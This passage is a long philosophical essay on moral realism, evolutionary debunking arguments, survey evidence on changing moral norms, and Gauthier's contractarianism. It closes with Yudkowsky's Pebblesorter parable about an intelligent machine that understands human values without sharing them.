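Enoch's third factor, the goodness of survival, also supports less of morality than it seems to. Selection probably favoured hostility to outsiders as well as care for children, and both may have helped our ancestors survive. A realist has to rely on further moral judgments to keep one and reject the other. Even if Enoch's argument works, the goodness of survival supports our moral beliefs regardless of how many people share them.

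### Can we know that evolution misled us?

The philosopher Katia Vavova thinks Street has to make a moral assumption too. Katzke explains Vavova's argument as a dilemma in *Debunking Debunking’s Debunkers*. Debunkers assume that the moral beliefs that were useful to hold differ from the true ones. This is very plausible, since hardly anyone thinks the right act is whichever one leaves the most descendants, but it is a moral claim. If Street may rely on a moral claim because it is obvious, Enoch may rely on the claim that survival is good. If nobody may rely on moral claims, Street has no reason to think selection led us away from the truth.

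Street could say that she doesn't need to show that our moral beliefs are mistaken, because we have no independent reason to think they are right. Vavova replies that this standard would also rule out trusting our senses, since every reason we have to trust them depends on something we have seen, heard or felt. Parfit imagined a despot who orders us to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about what time it is. We couldn't do it, but that wouldn't be evidence that the clock is wrong.

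Katzke thinks Street can escape the dilemma by borrowing the assumption from her opponents. Realists believe that what is right differs from what helps us reproduce. If this belief, together with the facts about evolution, implies that they can't trust their moral beliefs, then realism undermines itself, whatever Street believes. Only a realist like Katzke's imaginary Gabe, who thinks the right act is by definition the one evolution favours, would avoid this problem.

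Vavova's argument is strongest against the demand that we prove all our moral beliefs from outside morality. Her comparison with the senses is weaker, because we can check sight against touch and explain how light from a table lets us see it, whereas a non-naturalist has no similar explanation of how anyone detects wrongness. We may still be entitled to believe that betrayal is wrong, just as we may be entitled to trust Parfit's clock. But if people's moral intuitions all come from the same source, like clocks set by the same watch, their agreement is no better evidence that betrayal is wrong than one person's intuition would be.

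### Companions in guilt

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer defends moral knowledge by comparing it to mathematical knowledge. Numbers don't cause anything to happen, yet we know that 7 + 5 = 12, presumably by reasoning. If we couldn't know moral facts because they have no effects, we couldn't know mathematical facts either. Since we do know some mathematics, perhaps we can know some moral truths in the same way. Philosophers call this a "companions in guilt" argument because it defends one kind of knowledge by pointing out that the same objection would apply to another kind we already accept.

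Joyce's example of the three lions suggests, in reply, that correct arithmetic helps people survive in a way that a correct moral belief might not. But someone running from the lions needs to know only that there is still a lion behind them, which we can state without mentioning numbers. It may be as hard to explain how evolution enabled us to know about numbers as how it enabled us to know about wrongness.

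The comparison with mathematics is a good answer to anyone who rejects moral knowledge only because moral facts have no effects. It doesn't show that moral judgment is as reliable as mathematics. Mathematicians from any country can check a proof line by line and find the mistake, but two people who disagree about abortion often have no comparable procedure. An anti-realist can also accept the comparison and conclude that both morality and numbers are useful fictions.

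Beliefs about evidence may offer a better comparison with moral beliefs. Joyce thinks moral beliefs evolved to help people resist temptation. According to Levy and Levy, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, the same explanation would fit the belief that you ought to store food, or that falling temperatures are a reason to expect bad weather. If it discredits all such beliefs, it also discredits our reasons for believing in evolution, which the debunking argument depends on.

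But Levy and Levy also suggest that selection favored accurate beliefs about evidence, since someone who wrongly thinks that falling temperatures are a sign of bad weather will waste a lot of effort. This difference makes it easier to debunk morality without debunking science, provided that the usefulness of moral beliefs doesn't also depend on their accuracy.

### What if moral facts are natural facts?

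Some naturalists think shared moral intuitions can be evidence of moral truths. For David Copp, morality has the function of enabling a society to meet its needs, and moral truths depend on which rules would do this best. He argues that realists need only show that selection tended to lead us towards true moral beliefs, not that it favoured them because they were true. If selection favoured rules that helped groups cooperate, and groups that cooperate meet their needs better, then our moral beliefs are likely to be roughly right.

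Street replies that Copp has assumed the answer. He begins with a theory of what is right, then observes that selection pushed us in that direction. Gabe could argue in the same way that if the right act is the one evolution favours, evolution was bound to give us a good sense of right and wrong. Copp's theory is much more attractive than Gabe's, but we judge that by the moral intuitions Street is asking about.

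Artiga thinks naturalists can at least answer Street's claim that her own explanation is simpler. Street's dilemma starts by supposing that realism is true, so she can't count the existence of moral facts against the realist's explanation. If she does, she is only repeating an old objection to realism. Someone who rejects angels because a world without them is simpler doesn't strengthen the argument by adding that beliefs which track angels would make the world even more complicated. And if moral facts are certain social facts, everyone already accepts that they exist.

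This is right about the number of things in the world, but a debunker can also ask for simplicity in how we explain our moral beliefs. Even if moral facts exist, we need some reason to think we formed those beliefs partly by detecting them, and Street's account of parental care doesn't require any such detection.

On a view like Copp's, if societies adopted rules separately and kept the ones that worked, their agreement could be evidence of which rules help people meet their needs. We would still need an argument that helping people meet their needs makes a rule right.

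### Doubts about the evolutionary story

Realists can also reject the debunkers' biological claims. Levy and Levy point out that attitudes to slavery, women and gay people have changed dramatically within a few centuries or even decades, far too fast for genetic evolution to explain. They also suspect Street of choosing convenient examples. Natural selection might well have favoured the beliefs that men may philander, that contraception is wrong and that people may kill their stepchildren, but few people hold all three.

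Their most interesting objection concerns the models. Biologists say that a gene for helping relatives can spread if

*rB* − *C* > 0,

where *B* is the benefit to the relative, *C* is the cost to the helper and *r* is how closely they are related. Suppose that *r* is 1/2 and the help costs the parent 3. The gene can spread if the child gains 8, since 4 − 3 = 1. But if the child gains only 4, the result is 2 − 3 = −1, and the parent does better to refuse. The theory therefore predicts quarrels within families as well as devotion. It is also a theory about behaviour. A bird can feed its chicks without believing that it ought to, so a model that explains the feeding doesn't yet explain the belief.

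Levy and Levy, like Prinz, think a rule can be widespread simply because it is a sensible solution to a common problem. If people arrived at the rule by learning from one another, they may have been sensitive to evidence and consistency, as they are when they learn science.

Street has a partial answer, since she thinks her dilemma applies to cultural influences as well as biological ones. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, advises debunkers to use other kinds of history alongside evolution. They would then have to explain many moral changes one at a time, which is much more work than appealing once to natural selection. Levy and Levy accept that realists also need a credible account of how people came to know moral truths.

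This reply also creates a problem for realists who argue from shared psychology. Their argument requires that evolution fixed part of the content of morality, so if they reject that claim to avoid Street's objection, they lose their second premise.

### The spread of liberal values

Huemer thinks history provides the account that realists need. He argues that the world has been moving for centuries towards liberalism, by which he means a broad outlook of treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless violence. The murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has now outlawed slavery, and most have given women the vote. In 1804 the American vice president, Aaron Burr, killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over insults, which would be unthinkable now.

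Huemer argues that natural selection can't explain the spread of liberal values. If these values helped people reproduce, it is odd that they didn't spread during the first two hundred thousand years of human history. If they didn't help, selection doesn't explain them. And if they have only recently become useful, they still spread too quickly for selection to be the cause. The decline of American racism in the 1960s, for example, didn't come from racists having fewer children.

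His own explanation is that people have slowly discovered that liberal values are correct. In any society, some people are a little less biased than their neighbours and notice a few of its mistakes. They tend to be thoughtful and influential, so they persuade others, and the next generation of reformers can go further. Locke argued for tolerating other religions but could not accept tolerating atheists. Once people were used to religious toleration, extending it to atheists became easier to accept.

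Huemer argues that if slavery is unjust and moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time, we should expect people to recognise its injustice eventually and abolish it. He doesn't claim that the injustice caused abolition by acting as a physical force. To those who object that his own beliefs come from his culture, he replies that most of us also believe the earth is 4.5 billion years old because of our culture, so the important question is whether the culture had a reliable way of finding out.

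The comparison with witnesses exposes a weakness in this argument, because the countries that abolished slavery or gave women the vote didn't do so independently. Reformers borrowed one another's arguments, powerful states pressured weaker ones, and India's independence movement inspired others. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together in 1948, just after a war that had involved most of them. The number of independent witnesses is therefore far smaller than the number of countries that agree.

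Moral agreement can also be explained without appealing to moral truth. *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (Cofnas, 2020) argues that many people support liberal values because they benefit from them, and that people find it easier to empathise with others as societies grow richer and better at suppressing violence. Cofnas thinks this empathy is itself open to an evolutionary debunking argument, so convergence alone supports neither realism nor anti-realism. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that rising wealth fits the pattern of changing values much better than the gradual discovery of moral truth does.

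The end of slavery fits both kinds of explanation. People had condemned slavery long before any large movement succeeded in abolishing it, and abolition became easier once employers could rely on wage labour. This suggests moral insight was not enough to end slavery. Huemer never says it was, and people still had to think slavery was worth abolishing.

The biggest problem with Huemer's argument is its assumption that moral beliefs become more accurate over time. We think they do because we judge the past by our own values. If societies had moved away from equality instead, people might now see that change as progress. Huemer's best reply is that liberal values don't seem to be the product of a bias, since people who follow them favour their own families and nations less than genes or custom would lead them to. That is some reason to trust these values, but a value can go against one evolved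 tendency by drawing on another, such as sympathy.

Cofnas's argument is less of a problem for a naturalist like Sterelny. If people turned to liberal values because they found that equal treatment served more people's interests, they may have been learning what makes cooperation work.

### How opinions changed on 33 moral issues

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, measured recent changes in moral opinion directly. They used repeated surveys of people in 94 societies on 33 moral issues, though not every society had data on every issue. The table shows the factor by which the odds that a person held an opinion changed per decade, so a figure of 2 would mean the odds doubled.

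| Opinion | Societies | Change in odds per decade | Do arguments about harm, fairness and liberty favour it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 92 | × 1.90 | Yes |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 45 | × 1.70 | Yes |
| Divorce can be justified | 93 | × 1.43 | Yes |
| Parents can be justified in beating their children | 35 | × 1.15 | No |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 25 | × 0.79 | Yes |
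| Adultery can be justified | 37 | × 0.78 | Barely |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | 42 | × 0.68 | No |

The last column comes from a separate survey of 965 people in Greece and the United States, who said which arguments could support each opinion. Answers in the two countries were almost identical. Strimling and colleagues predicted that opinions would move in the direction best supported by arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, because these appeal to nearly everyone. They expected arguments about loyalty, authority and purity to appeal mainly to moral conservatives.

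This could change a whole society. Suppose 100 liberals on each side of an issue hear an argument from the other side. Ten might switch to the opinion that fairness supports, while only five switch away from it. Among conservatives, ten switch each way, so the balance of opinion among them stays the same at first. But as more liberals adopt the opinion that fairness supports, conservatives hear it defended more often and start to adopt it too.

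The prediction was fairly accurate, with a correlation of 0.63 between this kind of support and the actual change across the 33 issues. When the researchers repeatedly split the societies into two random halves, the changes in the two halves always correlated, at between 0.57 and 0.95. The clearest exception was immigrants' rights, perhaps because the number of migrants had grown and people worried about the consequences. Support for beating children also rose, which doesn't fit Huemer's account either.

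Societies can move in the same direction without converging. Those that relied more on arguments about harm and fairness had already moved further when the surveys began, and they then moved faster, so the gap between societies was growing on the scale that Strimling and colleagues used. The surveys cover only a few decades and provide less evidence about poorer countries, so they can't show what happens over centuries.

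Strimling and colleagues say the trend depends on which arguments people find persuasive, but they don't assume that any of these arguments are sound. The surveys fit two explanations of why arguments about harm and fairness persuade nearly everyone. Huemer could say that the arguments are good, while a debunker could say that nearly everyone evolved to feel sympathy and resent unfair treatment.

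### Agreement among ideal reasoners

Real people are biased and badly informed, so perhaps a better test is what ideal reasoners would agree on. The philosopher Michael Smith argues that moral debate has tended to bring people's views together. He infers that today's disagreements would probably disappear if everyone were rational and fully informed. He thinks the best explanation for such agreement is that there are moral facts people can know.

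*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* challenges the inference, because people's views can also converge for reasons unrelated to good reasoning, such as when one country conquers another and runs its schools. Smith would therefore need separate historical evidence that past agreement came from good reasoning.

It is also hard to say which reasoners count as ideal. If we require them to care about strangers, they will agree that strangers matter, but only because we chose them for caring. If we require only consistency and knowledge of the non-moral facts, the consistent Caligula qualifies, and he won't agree with the rest of us about torture.

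If all well-informed and consistent human beings agreed on a moral rule, they might have discovered a fact, or they might have started with the same feelings and worked out what follows from them. Constructivists would also expect this agreement, and would say that the rule is true because these people would accept it. Realists have to say that people would accept the rule because it is true. To tell these explanations apart, we would need reasoners who began with very different feelings and still reached the same conclusion, as mathematicians with different temperaments do.

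Persistent disagreement would be more informative than agreement. It would be a serious problem for realists who think that reason alone can lead anyone to the moral truth, but less of a problem for those who think that some people, however clever, are unable to recognize it.

### Do people experience morality as objective?

Many realists argue that morality seems objective, and that we should accept that it is unless we have a good reason not to. Researchers have tested whether most people see morality as objective.

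Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, read seven short stories to 237 adults in five small-scale societies, a Ukrainian village and urban California. In each story, a man did something plainly harmful or unjust, such as beating his wife without provocation or cheating a stranger at a market. Participants rated how bad this was on a five-point scale. They then said how bad it would be if an authority figure had called it "not bad", if it had happened long ago, and if it had happened far away.

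In all seven societies, people thought the same act was less bad if it happened long ago or far away. In four, they also thought it was less bad if an authority approved. The effects were largest among the Ukrainian villagers and smallest on the Fijian island of Yasawa, with the Californians in between. Participants did not generally think that distance or approval made the acts acceptable.

Fessler and colleagues think we should expect this if moral judgment evolved to help people deal with their neighbours. Condemning a local thief can protect you or improve your reputation, but you gain very little by condemning one who lived centuries ago. They acknowledge that some participants may have been reporting what people in the other time or place would think, but they doubt this explains the results, partly because people often imagine the past was more moral than the present.

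The questions about time and place mostly test whether people think wrongness varies, and a realist can accept that it does. For example, someone who cheats where everyone cheats may be less to blame. The question about authority is closer to the dispute over realism, because it tests whether people think somebody's opinion can make an act less wrong. In four societies, people's answers suggest they think it can, at least a little.

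In *Examining Overlap in Behavioral and Neural Representations of Morals, Facts, and Preferences*, Theriault, Waytz and colleagues showed 68 adults 72 statements, a third of them factual, a third moral and a third about preferences. Participants rated how much each statement was about facts, about morals and about preferences, from 1 to 6. The moral statements averaged 4.82 for morals, 4.21 for preferences and 2.11 for facts.

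The researchers then scanned the brains of 25 other people while they read the same statements. Compared with factual statements, moral statements and preferences both produced more activity in parts of the medial prefrontal cortex that people use when they think about other people. The researchers found no area where moral and factual statements both produced more activity than preferences did. They think moral statements and preferences have this in common because both lead us to think about what is in someone's mind.

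That doesn't make moral truth a matter of opinion. "Your mother is worried about you" also makes us think about someone's mind, but it is either true or false whatever you want to believe. A realist can likewise accept that moral facts depend partly on states of mind. The ratings are harder for a realist to explain away, although some participants may have given a high score for preferences just because they knew people disagree.

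If Theriault and colleagues are right about how people see moral claims, realists can't rely so easily on taking morality at face value. Error theorists would have a problem too, because if most people who say eating meat is wrong are expressing something closer to a preference, they may not be making the mistake error theorists attribute to them. Stanford would also have less to explain, because his theory is about why moral demands seem to come from outside us.

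## Does the core bind those who do not share it?

Imagine a man who can cheat a friend who once helped him. He would gain by it, nobody would ever find out, and he wouldn't feel guilty. He agrees that people everywhere condemn ingratitude and that societies work badly if nobody returns favours. But one more betrayal won't ruin his society, so he can cheat and still benefit from other people's cooperation.

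Hume described a "sensible knave" who is honest as a general policy but takes advantage of the exceptions. He admitted that it would be hard to find an argument to convince a knave who felt no revulsion at the idea of cheating.

Many people think the knave has a reason to be loyal whatever he wants. If they are right, the rule against betrayal has normative authority, but it is hard to see how facts about cooperation could give it that authority. If heavy lorries are wearing out a bridge, a driver who wants the bridge to last has a reason to use a lighter lorry, provided that one lorry makes a difference. A driver who is about to leave the country may have no such reason, and the knave is in much the same position.

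### Etiquette, club rules and moral rules

Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do if they want something, from categorical ones, which apply regardless of what they want. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Philippa Foot questions whether moral rules are categorical in any special sense.

If you tell a traveller to take a certain train because you think he is going home, you will take back the advice when you learn he is going somewhere else. But if you tell the knave he shouldn't cheat his friend, you won't take it back when he says he wants to. This may seem to show that moral rules give everyone a reason to obey them.

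Foot points out that people don't take back rules of etiquette either. A club secretary who has told a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room won't take it back on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks. The rule still applies to the member, but he may have no reason to follow it. So showing that a moral rule applies to the knave doesn't show that he has a reason to obey it.

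Foot concludes that someone who rejects morality can be convicted "of villainy but not of inconsistency". He need not be irrational either, because irrational people defeat their own purposes and he may achieve his. Foot suggests that moral rules seem inescapable partly because adults teach them so strictly. People can feel that they have to do something when nothing compels them, just as they can feel that they are falling when they are not moving downwards.

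Foot rejects Kant's view that people who do the right thing because of something they want are acting selfishly. She argues that someone who helps a stranger because they care about the stranger's suffering has no ulterior motive. Foot compares moral people to the citizens of Leningrad during the siege, who held out because they were devoted to the city, even though nothing guaranteed that their neighbours would stay devoted too. She suggests that we think of ourselves as volunteers fighting for liberty and justice.

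Beck (1971), in *Mrs. Foot on the Sufficiency of Hypothetical Imperatives*, a response to an earlier version of Foot's article, notes that such a system could work in practice if people shared the relevant desires. A universal core would help, because if nearly everyone cares about their friends, nearly everyone has a reason not to betray them. But the knave does not care, so he lacks this reason. Foot agrees that we can correctly say he morally ought to care, but she denies that this gives him a reason. She thinks people who say it does treat the word "ought" as if it had a "magic force".

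Foot later gave up this view. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she explains that she had assumed reasons must be based on a person's desires. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she compares a bad person to a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt, and treats both as defective members of their species. But the knave can ask why he should care about being a good member of his species, and Foot still has to explain why belonging to it gives him reasons to act regardless of what he wants.

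### Does morality need normative authority?

Joyce agrees with the early Foot that the knave has no reasons that are independent of what he wants, but draws a different conclusion. In an example from *The Myth of Morality* (2001), a man forced to fight as a gladiator can save his life by throwing sand in his opponent's eyes. The rules of combat forbid this, but he has no real reason to obey them. Joyce thinks that when people call an act morally wrong, they mean that everyone has a real reason not to do it, whatever they want, and not just that it breaks a rule like the gladiator's. Since he thinks there are no such reasons, he concludes that their moral claims are untrue.

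The philosopher Stephen Finlay also denies that any rule has this kind of authority, but argues that moral claims don't presuppose it. Joyce replied that this interpretation of morality was implausible, and Finlay defended his objection in *Errors upon Errors* (2010). If Finlay is right, "betrayal is wrong" can be true even though the knave has no reason to care.

Sterelny and Fraser discuss the possibility that ordinary people think a moral rule gives everyone an overriding reason to follow it. If this is essential to the idea of a moral rule, there are no moral facts in the strict sense. But there could still be facts that come close to moral facts, such as which rules sustain cooperation.

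Whether we should call these facts "moral" depends partly on when we should keep a word after learning that we were wrong about what it names. People once thought atoms were indivisible, and they kept the word "atom" after physicists split them. But they stopped calling women witches once they no longer believed in magic. I think moral words are more like "atom", because people would still use them for many of the same purposes if they gave up the idea that morality has authority.

 

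Non-naturalists think the knave does have a reason. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. It is hard to believe that he has no reason to avoid the agony just because he doesn't mind the prospect now. If facts about his own pain can give him reasons whatever he wants, perhaps facts about his friend's pain can give the knave reasons too. But we may think the man has a reason only because we imagine how he will feel on Tuesday, when he will want the pain to stop. The knave will never be bothered by his friend's pain in that way, so we can accept that the man has a reason without accepting that the knave has one.

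### Gauthier's argument from self-interest

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that even someone with no concern for others should keep agreements. If he is right, people who refuse to keep them are irrational by Foot's standard, because they defeat their own purposes.

*The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier, 1983) begins with people who each try to get as much as possible of whatever they value. This works well when their circumstances are fixed, as when a shopper in a competitive market takes prices as given and looks for the best buy. It works less well when people have to respond to one another's choices. Suppose Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away, and Brian wants to go only if Jane is there. Whatever they do, one of them will regret their own choice.

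Gauthier's more important charge is that egoists do worse by their own standards than some people who aren't egoists, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. He concludes that rational people would follow moral principles when they expect others to do the same. Rawls asks people to choose principles without knowing who they are, which Pinker's feudal lord could refuse to do. Gauthier allows the lord to know his position and tries to show that he would still gain by cooperating.

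MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* divides the argument of Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) into two steps. First, it is rational to become someone who acts morally towards others of the same kind, because this brings the best results a person can realistically get. Second, it is rational for someone who has become such a person to act morally towards those others. Gauthier calls such people "constrained maximizers". They keep a fair agreement even in the last round of a game, when an egoist playing tit-for-tat would have no further reason to cooperate.

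### When honesty pays

The exchange of caps illustrates the first step. Suppose people meet only once, agree to swap caps, and then decide in private whether to hand theirs over. An opportunist never hands over the cap, while an honest trader does so only if the other person seems honest.

As before, both get 2 if they swap and 1 if they keep their own caps. If only one hands over a cap, that person gets 0 and the other gets 3. Let *r* be the share of people who are honest, *p* the chance that two honest traders recognise each other and swap, and *q* the chance that an opportunist fools an honest trader. The average payoffs are:

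- Honest trader: 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- Opportunist: 1 + 2*rq*

Honest traders do better if *p*/*q* > (1 + *r*)/*r*, where *p* is the chance that they recognise one another, *q* is the chance that they are fooled, and *r* is the honest share of the population. When half the population is honest, honest traders must be more than three times as likely to recognise one another as to be fooled. The table assumes that they recognise one another 80% of the time.

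| Honest people | Opportunists who succeed in fooling them | Honest trader's payoff | Opportunist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1.35 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 40% | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.99 | 1.02 |

In the first row, honest traders do better than opportunists because they can find one another. In the second, they do worse because deception is too easy. In the third, opportunists are no better at deceiving people than in the first, but honest traders are so rare that what they gain by finding one another doesn't make up for what they lose by being cheated.

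McClennen (1988) notes in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that Gauthier defends keeping agreements only "under certain conditions", and the table shows how much depends on those conditions. A village where everyone knows each other may be like the first row, but a city or an online market may be more like the second. Even in the village, an unusually good liar could do better than everyone else.

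The second step is also doubtful. Suppose Rose has already given Bill her cap, and he will never see her again. He gets 2 if he gives her his cap and 3 if he keeps it. Gauthier thinks he should keep his word, because only someone who would do so could have won her trust. But it can be useful to have a disposition that sometimes leads to foolish acts. A shopkeeper might deter robbers by being the kind of person who would burn down the shop rather than give them anything. If a robber came anyway, burning it down would still be foolish.

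Sterelny and Fraser, who compare their view to Gauthier's, explain why people often keep their word in such cases. We became moral because morality was usually in our interests, but we don't recalculate those interests with every choice. They call this kind of commitment "ballistic", a word borrowed from Daniel Dennett, because it is like a missile that can't change course after launch. They suggest that if objective moral authority is anything, it is this commitment. That helps explain why most people feel bound by moral rules, but it gives a knave who lacks the commitment no reason to follow them.

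### People too weak to bargain

Gauthier's argument also fails if one side has nothing to offer or withhold. Suppose Rose is too weak to stop Bill from taking her cap. He gets 3 if he keeps both caps and only 2 from a fair exchange. Concern for his reputation may not stop him either, because he can rob people like Rose and still deal honestly with anyone strong enough to refuse him.

Gauthier tries to prevent this by requiring bargains to start from what people would have if nobody had gained by making others worse off. This would protect Rose, but Bill can take her cap if they don't bargain, so he has no self-interested reason to accept that starting point.

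Hume accepted a similar conclusion about imagined rational creatures who lived among us but were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought our humanity should lead us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice in the strict sense. Gauthier, too, accepts that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out animals and some severely disabled people. Most of us think we have duties to them because we care about them or because their suffering matters in itself. The first reason doesn't apply to someone who doesn't care, and the second depends on the kind of authority that Gauthier was trying to do without.

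### Darwin's hive-bees

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience if it became about as intelligent as a human. But he didn't expect its conscience to agree with ours. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere.

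Worker bees drive the males out of the hive when food becomes scarce, and the males soon die. The rule for helping relatives may explain why. It favours helping when *rB* − *C* > 0, where *r* is relatedness, *B* is the benefit to the relative and *C* is the cost to the helper. A worker's relatedness to her brother is 1/4, because males hatch from unfertilised eggs. Suppose that feeding him costs her 1. In early summer he may still mate with a queen, so the food might be worth 8 to him. Then 8/4 − 1 = 1, and the rule favours feeding him. By autumn the food might be worth only 1 to him. Then 1/4 − 1 = −3/4, and the rule no longer favours feeding him.

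If bees could think about morality, Sterelny and Fraser's account would seem to give them a duty to kill their brothers. A rule requiring the killing could belong to a near-optimal package of norms for a hive, so a bee who spared her brother out of pity would be making a moral mistake. This truth would be stance-independent, but it would give no human being a duty to kill anyone. Foot's later view has a similar result, because it might count a bee who spared her brother as defective.

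Street would say that the bees have reason to kill their brothers if they would still value doing so after full reflection. A Kantian could object that no rational brother would accept the rule. A non-naturalist could say that the killing is wrong if the brothers want to live, even if every worker thinks it is right. Most people would probably prefer this verdict. But the bees would find their duty as obvious as we find ours, and the non-naturalist would have to explain why our intuitions are a better guide than theirs.

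The principle of protecting the community is too general to be much of a common morality, because it can require people to kill their brothers. This is a problem for anyone who would defend a universal core by saying that the bees share this deeper principle with us and apply it in different circumstances, as Hume's narrator said of the Athenians.

### The Pebblesorters

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a species whose values, unlike the bees' concern for their hive, have nothing to do with cooperation or anyone's welfare. The Pebblesorters think the purpose of life is to make correct heaps of pebbles. They eat, mate and work only so that they can make more of these heaps.

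The pebble-sorters can't say what makes a heap correct, but the reader can work out that the number of pebbles has to be prime. Heaps of 23 and 29 are correct. An ancient leader made a heap of 91, which is 7 × 13, and his followers copied it for centuries before educated people began to suspect that it was wrong. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, showing that 1,957 is 103 × 19 and therefore not prime.

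The Pebblesorters therefore have intuitions, arguments and something that looks like moral progress. Some of their philosophers, the Heap Relativists, say that opinions about heaps merely drift and that no heap is really incorrect. They are wrong about a heap of 91 pebbles, which is incorrect whatever anyone thinks because 91 isn't prime. We understand this standard better than the Pebblesorters do, but it gives us no reason to start sorting pebbles.

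On Yudkowsky's account of "right", those who do not share the core would be unmoved by our standard, but this wouldn't make them mistaken about anything. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* compares a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips with one whose only goal is to make pencils. They act differently but don't disagree, because they aren't giving different answers to the same question.

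Yudkowsky warns against saying this about other people. He thinks even a psychopath shares our moral standard if, fully informed, the psychopath would take a pill that made him care about others. This is a useful test for the knave, though Yudkowsky admits that some psychopaths might refuse the pill. One reader asked about ordinary people who would take a pill to become psychopaths, and another guessed that many would. If that guess is right, many people who have the usual feelings don't want to keep them.

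Yudkowsky wrote the story as a warning about artificial intelligence. The Pebblesorters assume that any sufficiently intelligent machine would see that a heap of 8 is wrong, so they build one without worrying about what it will value. One reader objected that such a machine would easily work out that they meant prime numbers. It probably would, but it would make prime heaps only if it had been built to care about them. Yudkowsky concludes that a mind without human values could understand human morality without being moved by it.

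### Would other social species reach similar rules?

The Pebblesorters are an extreme case, and a species that had to cooperate to survive might be more like us. If all such species face the same games, as Pinker's argument suggests, they may all find the same solutions.

When unrelated creatures trade repeatedly and can gain by cheating, cooperation will last only if cheats lose something as a result. We should therefore expect any species that cooperates this way to avoid, punish or expel cheats. Such a species would probably understand what we mean by a broken promise.

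But most of these games have more than one equilibrium (a set of choices where nobody can do better by changing only their own). For the two people who want food worth 4 and risk an injury worth −10 if they fight, a rule that the newcomer takes the food is as productive as a rule that the holder keeps it. The newcomer rule is also stable, because a holder can expect −3 from fighting but gets 0 by giving way.

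The Mexican spider *Oecobius civitas* may follow a rule that favours newcomers. In 1976 the biologist J. Wesley Burgess reported that it gives up its hiding place when another spider enters. It then runs to a third spider's hiding place, and that spider leaves in turn. If these spiders could make moral judgements, they might think it wrong to turn away an intruder, whereas Curry and colleagues found respect for property in more human societies than any other rule.

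Sterelny and Fraser point out that some equilibria produce larger gains from cooperation than others. Competition between groups might therefore lead different species towards the more productive ones. But competition can't help when two equilibria are equally productive, as in the case of the food. It also doesn't determine how the gains are shared, since repeated play can sustain lopsided bargains as well as equal ones. And species don't all play the same games. Most worker bees leave no offspring, so they have much less to gain from competing with one another than we do.

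Even a species with rules exactly like ours might apply them only to its own members. They could keep every promise to one another and still treat us as Bill treats Rose, if they were strong enough to take what they wanted.
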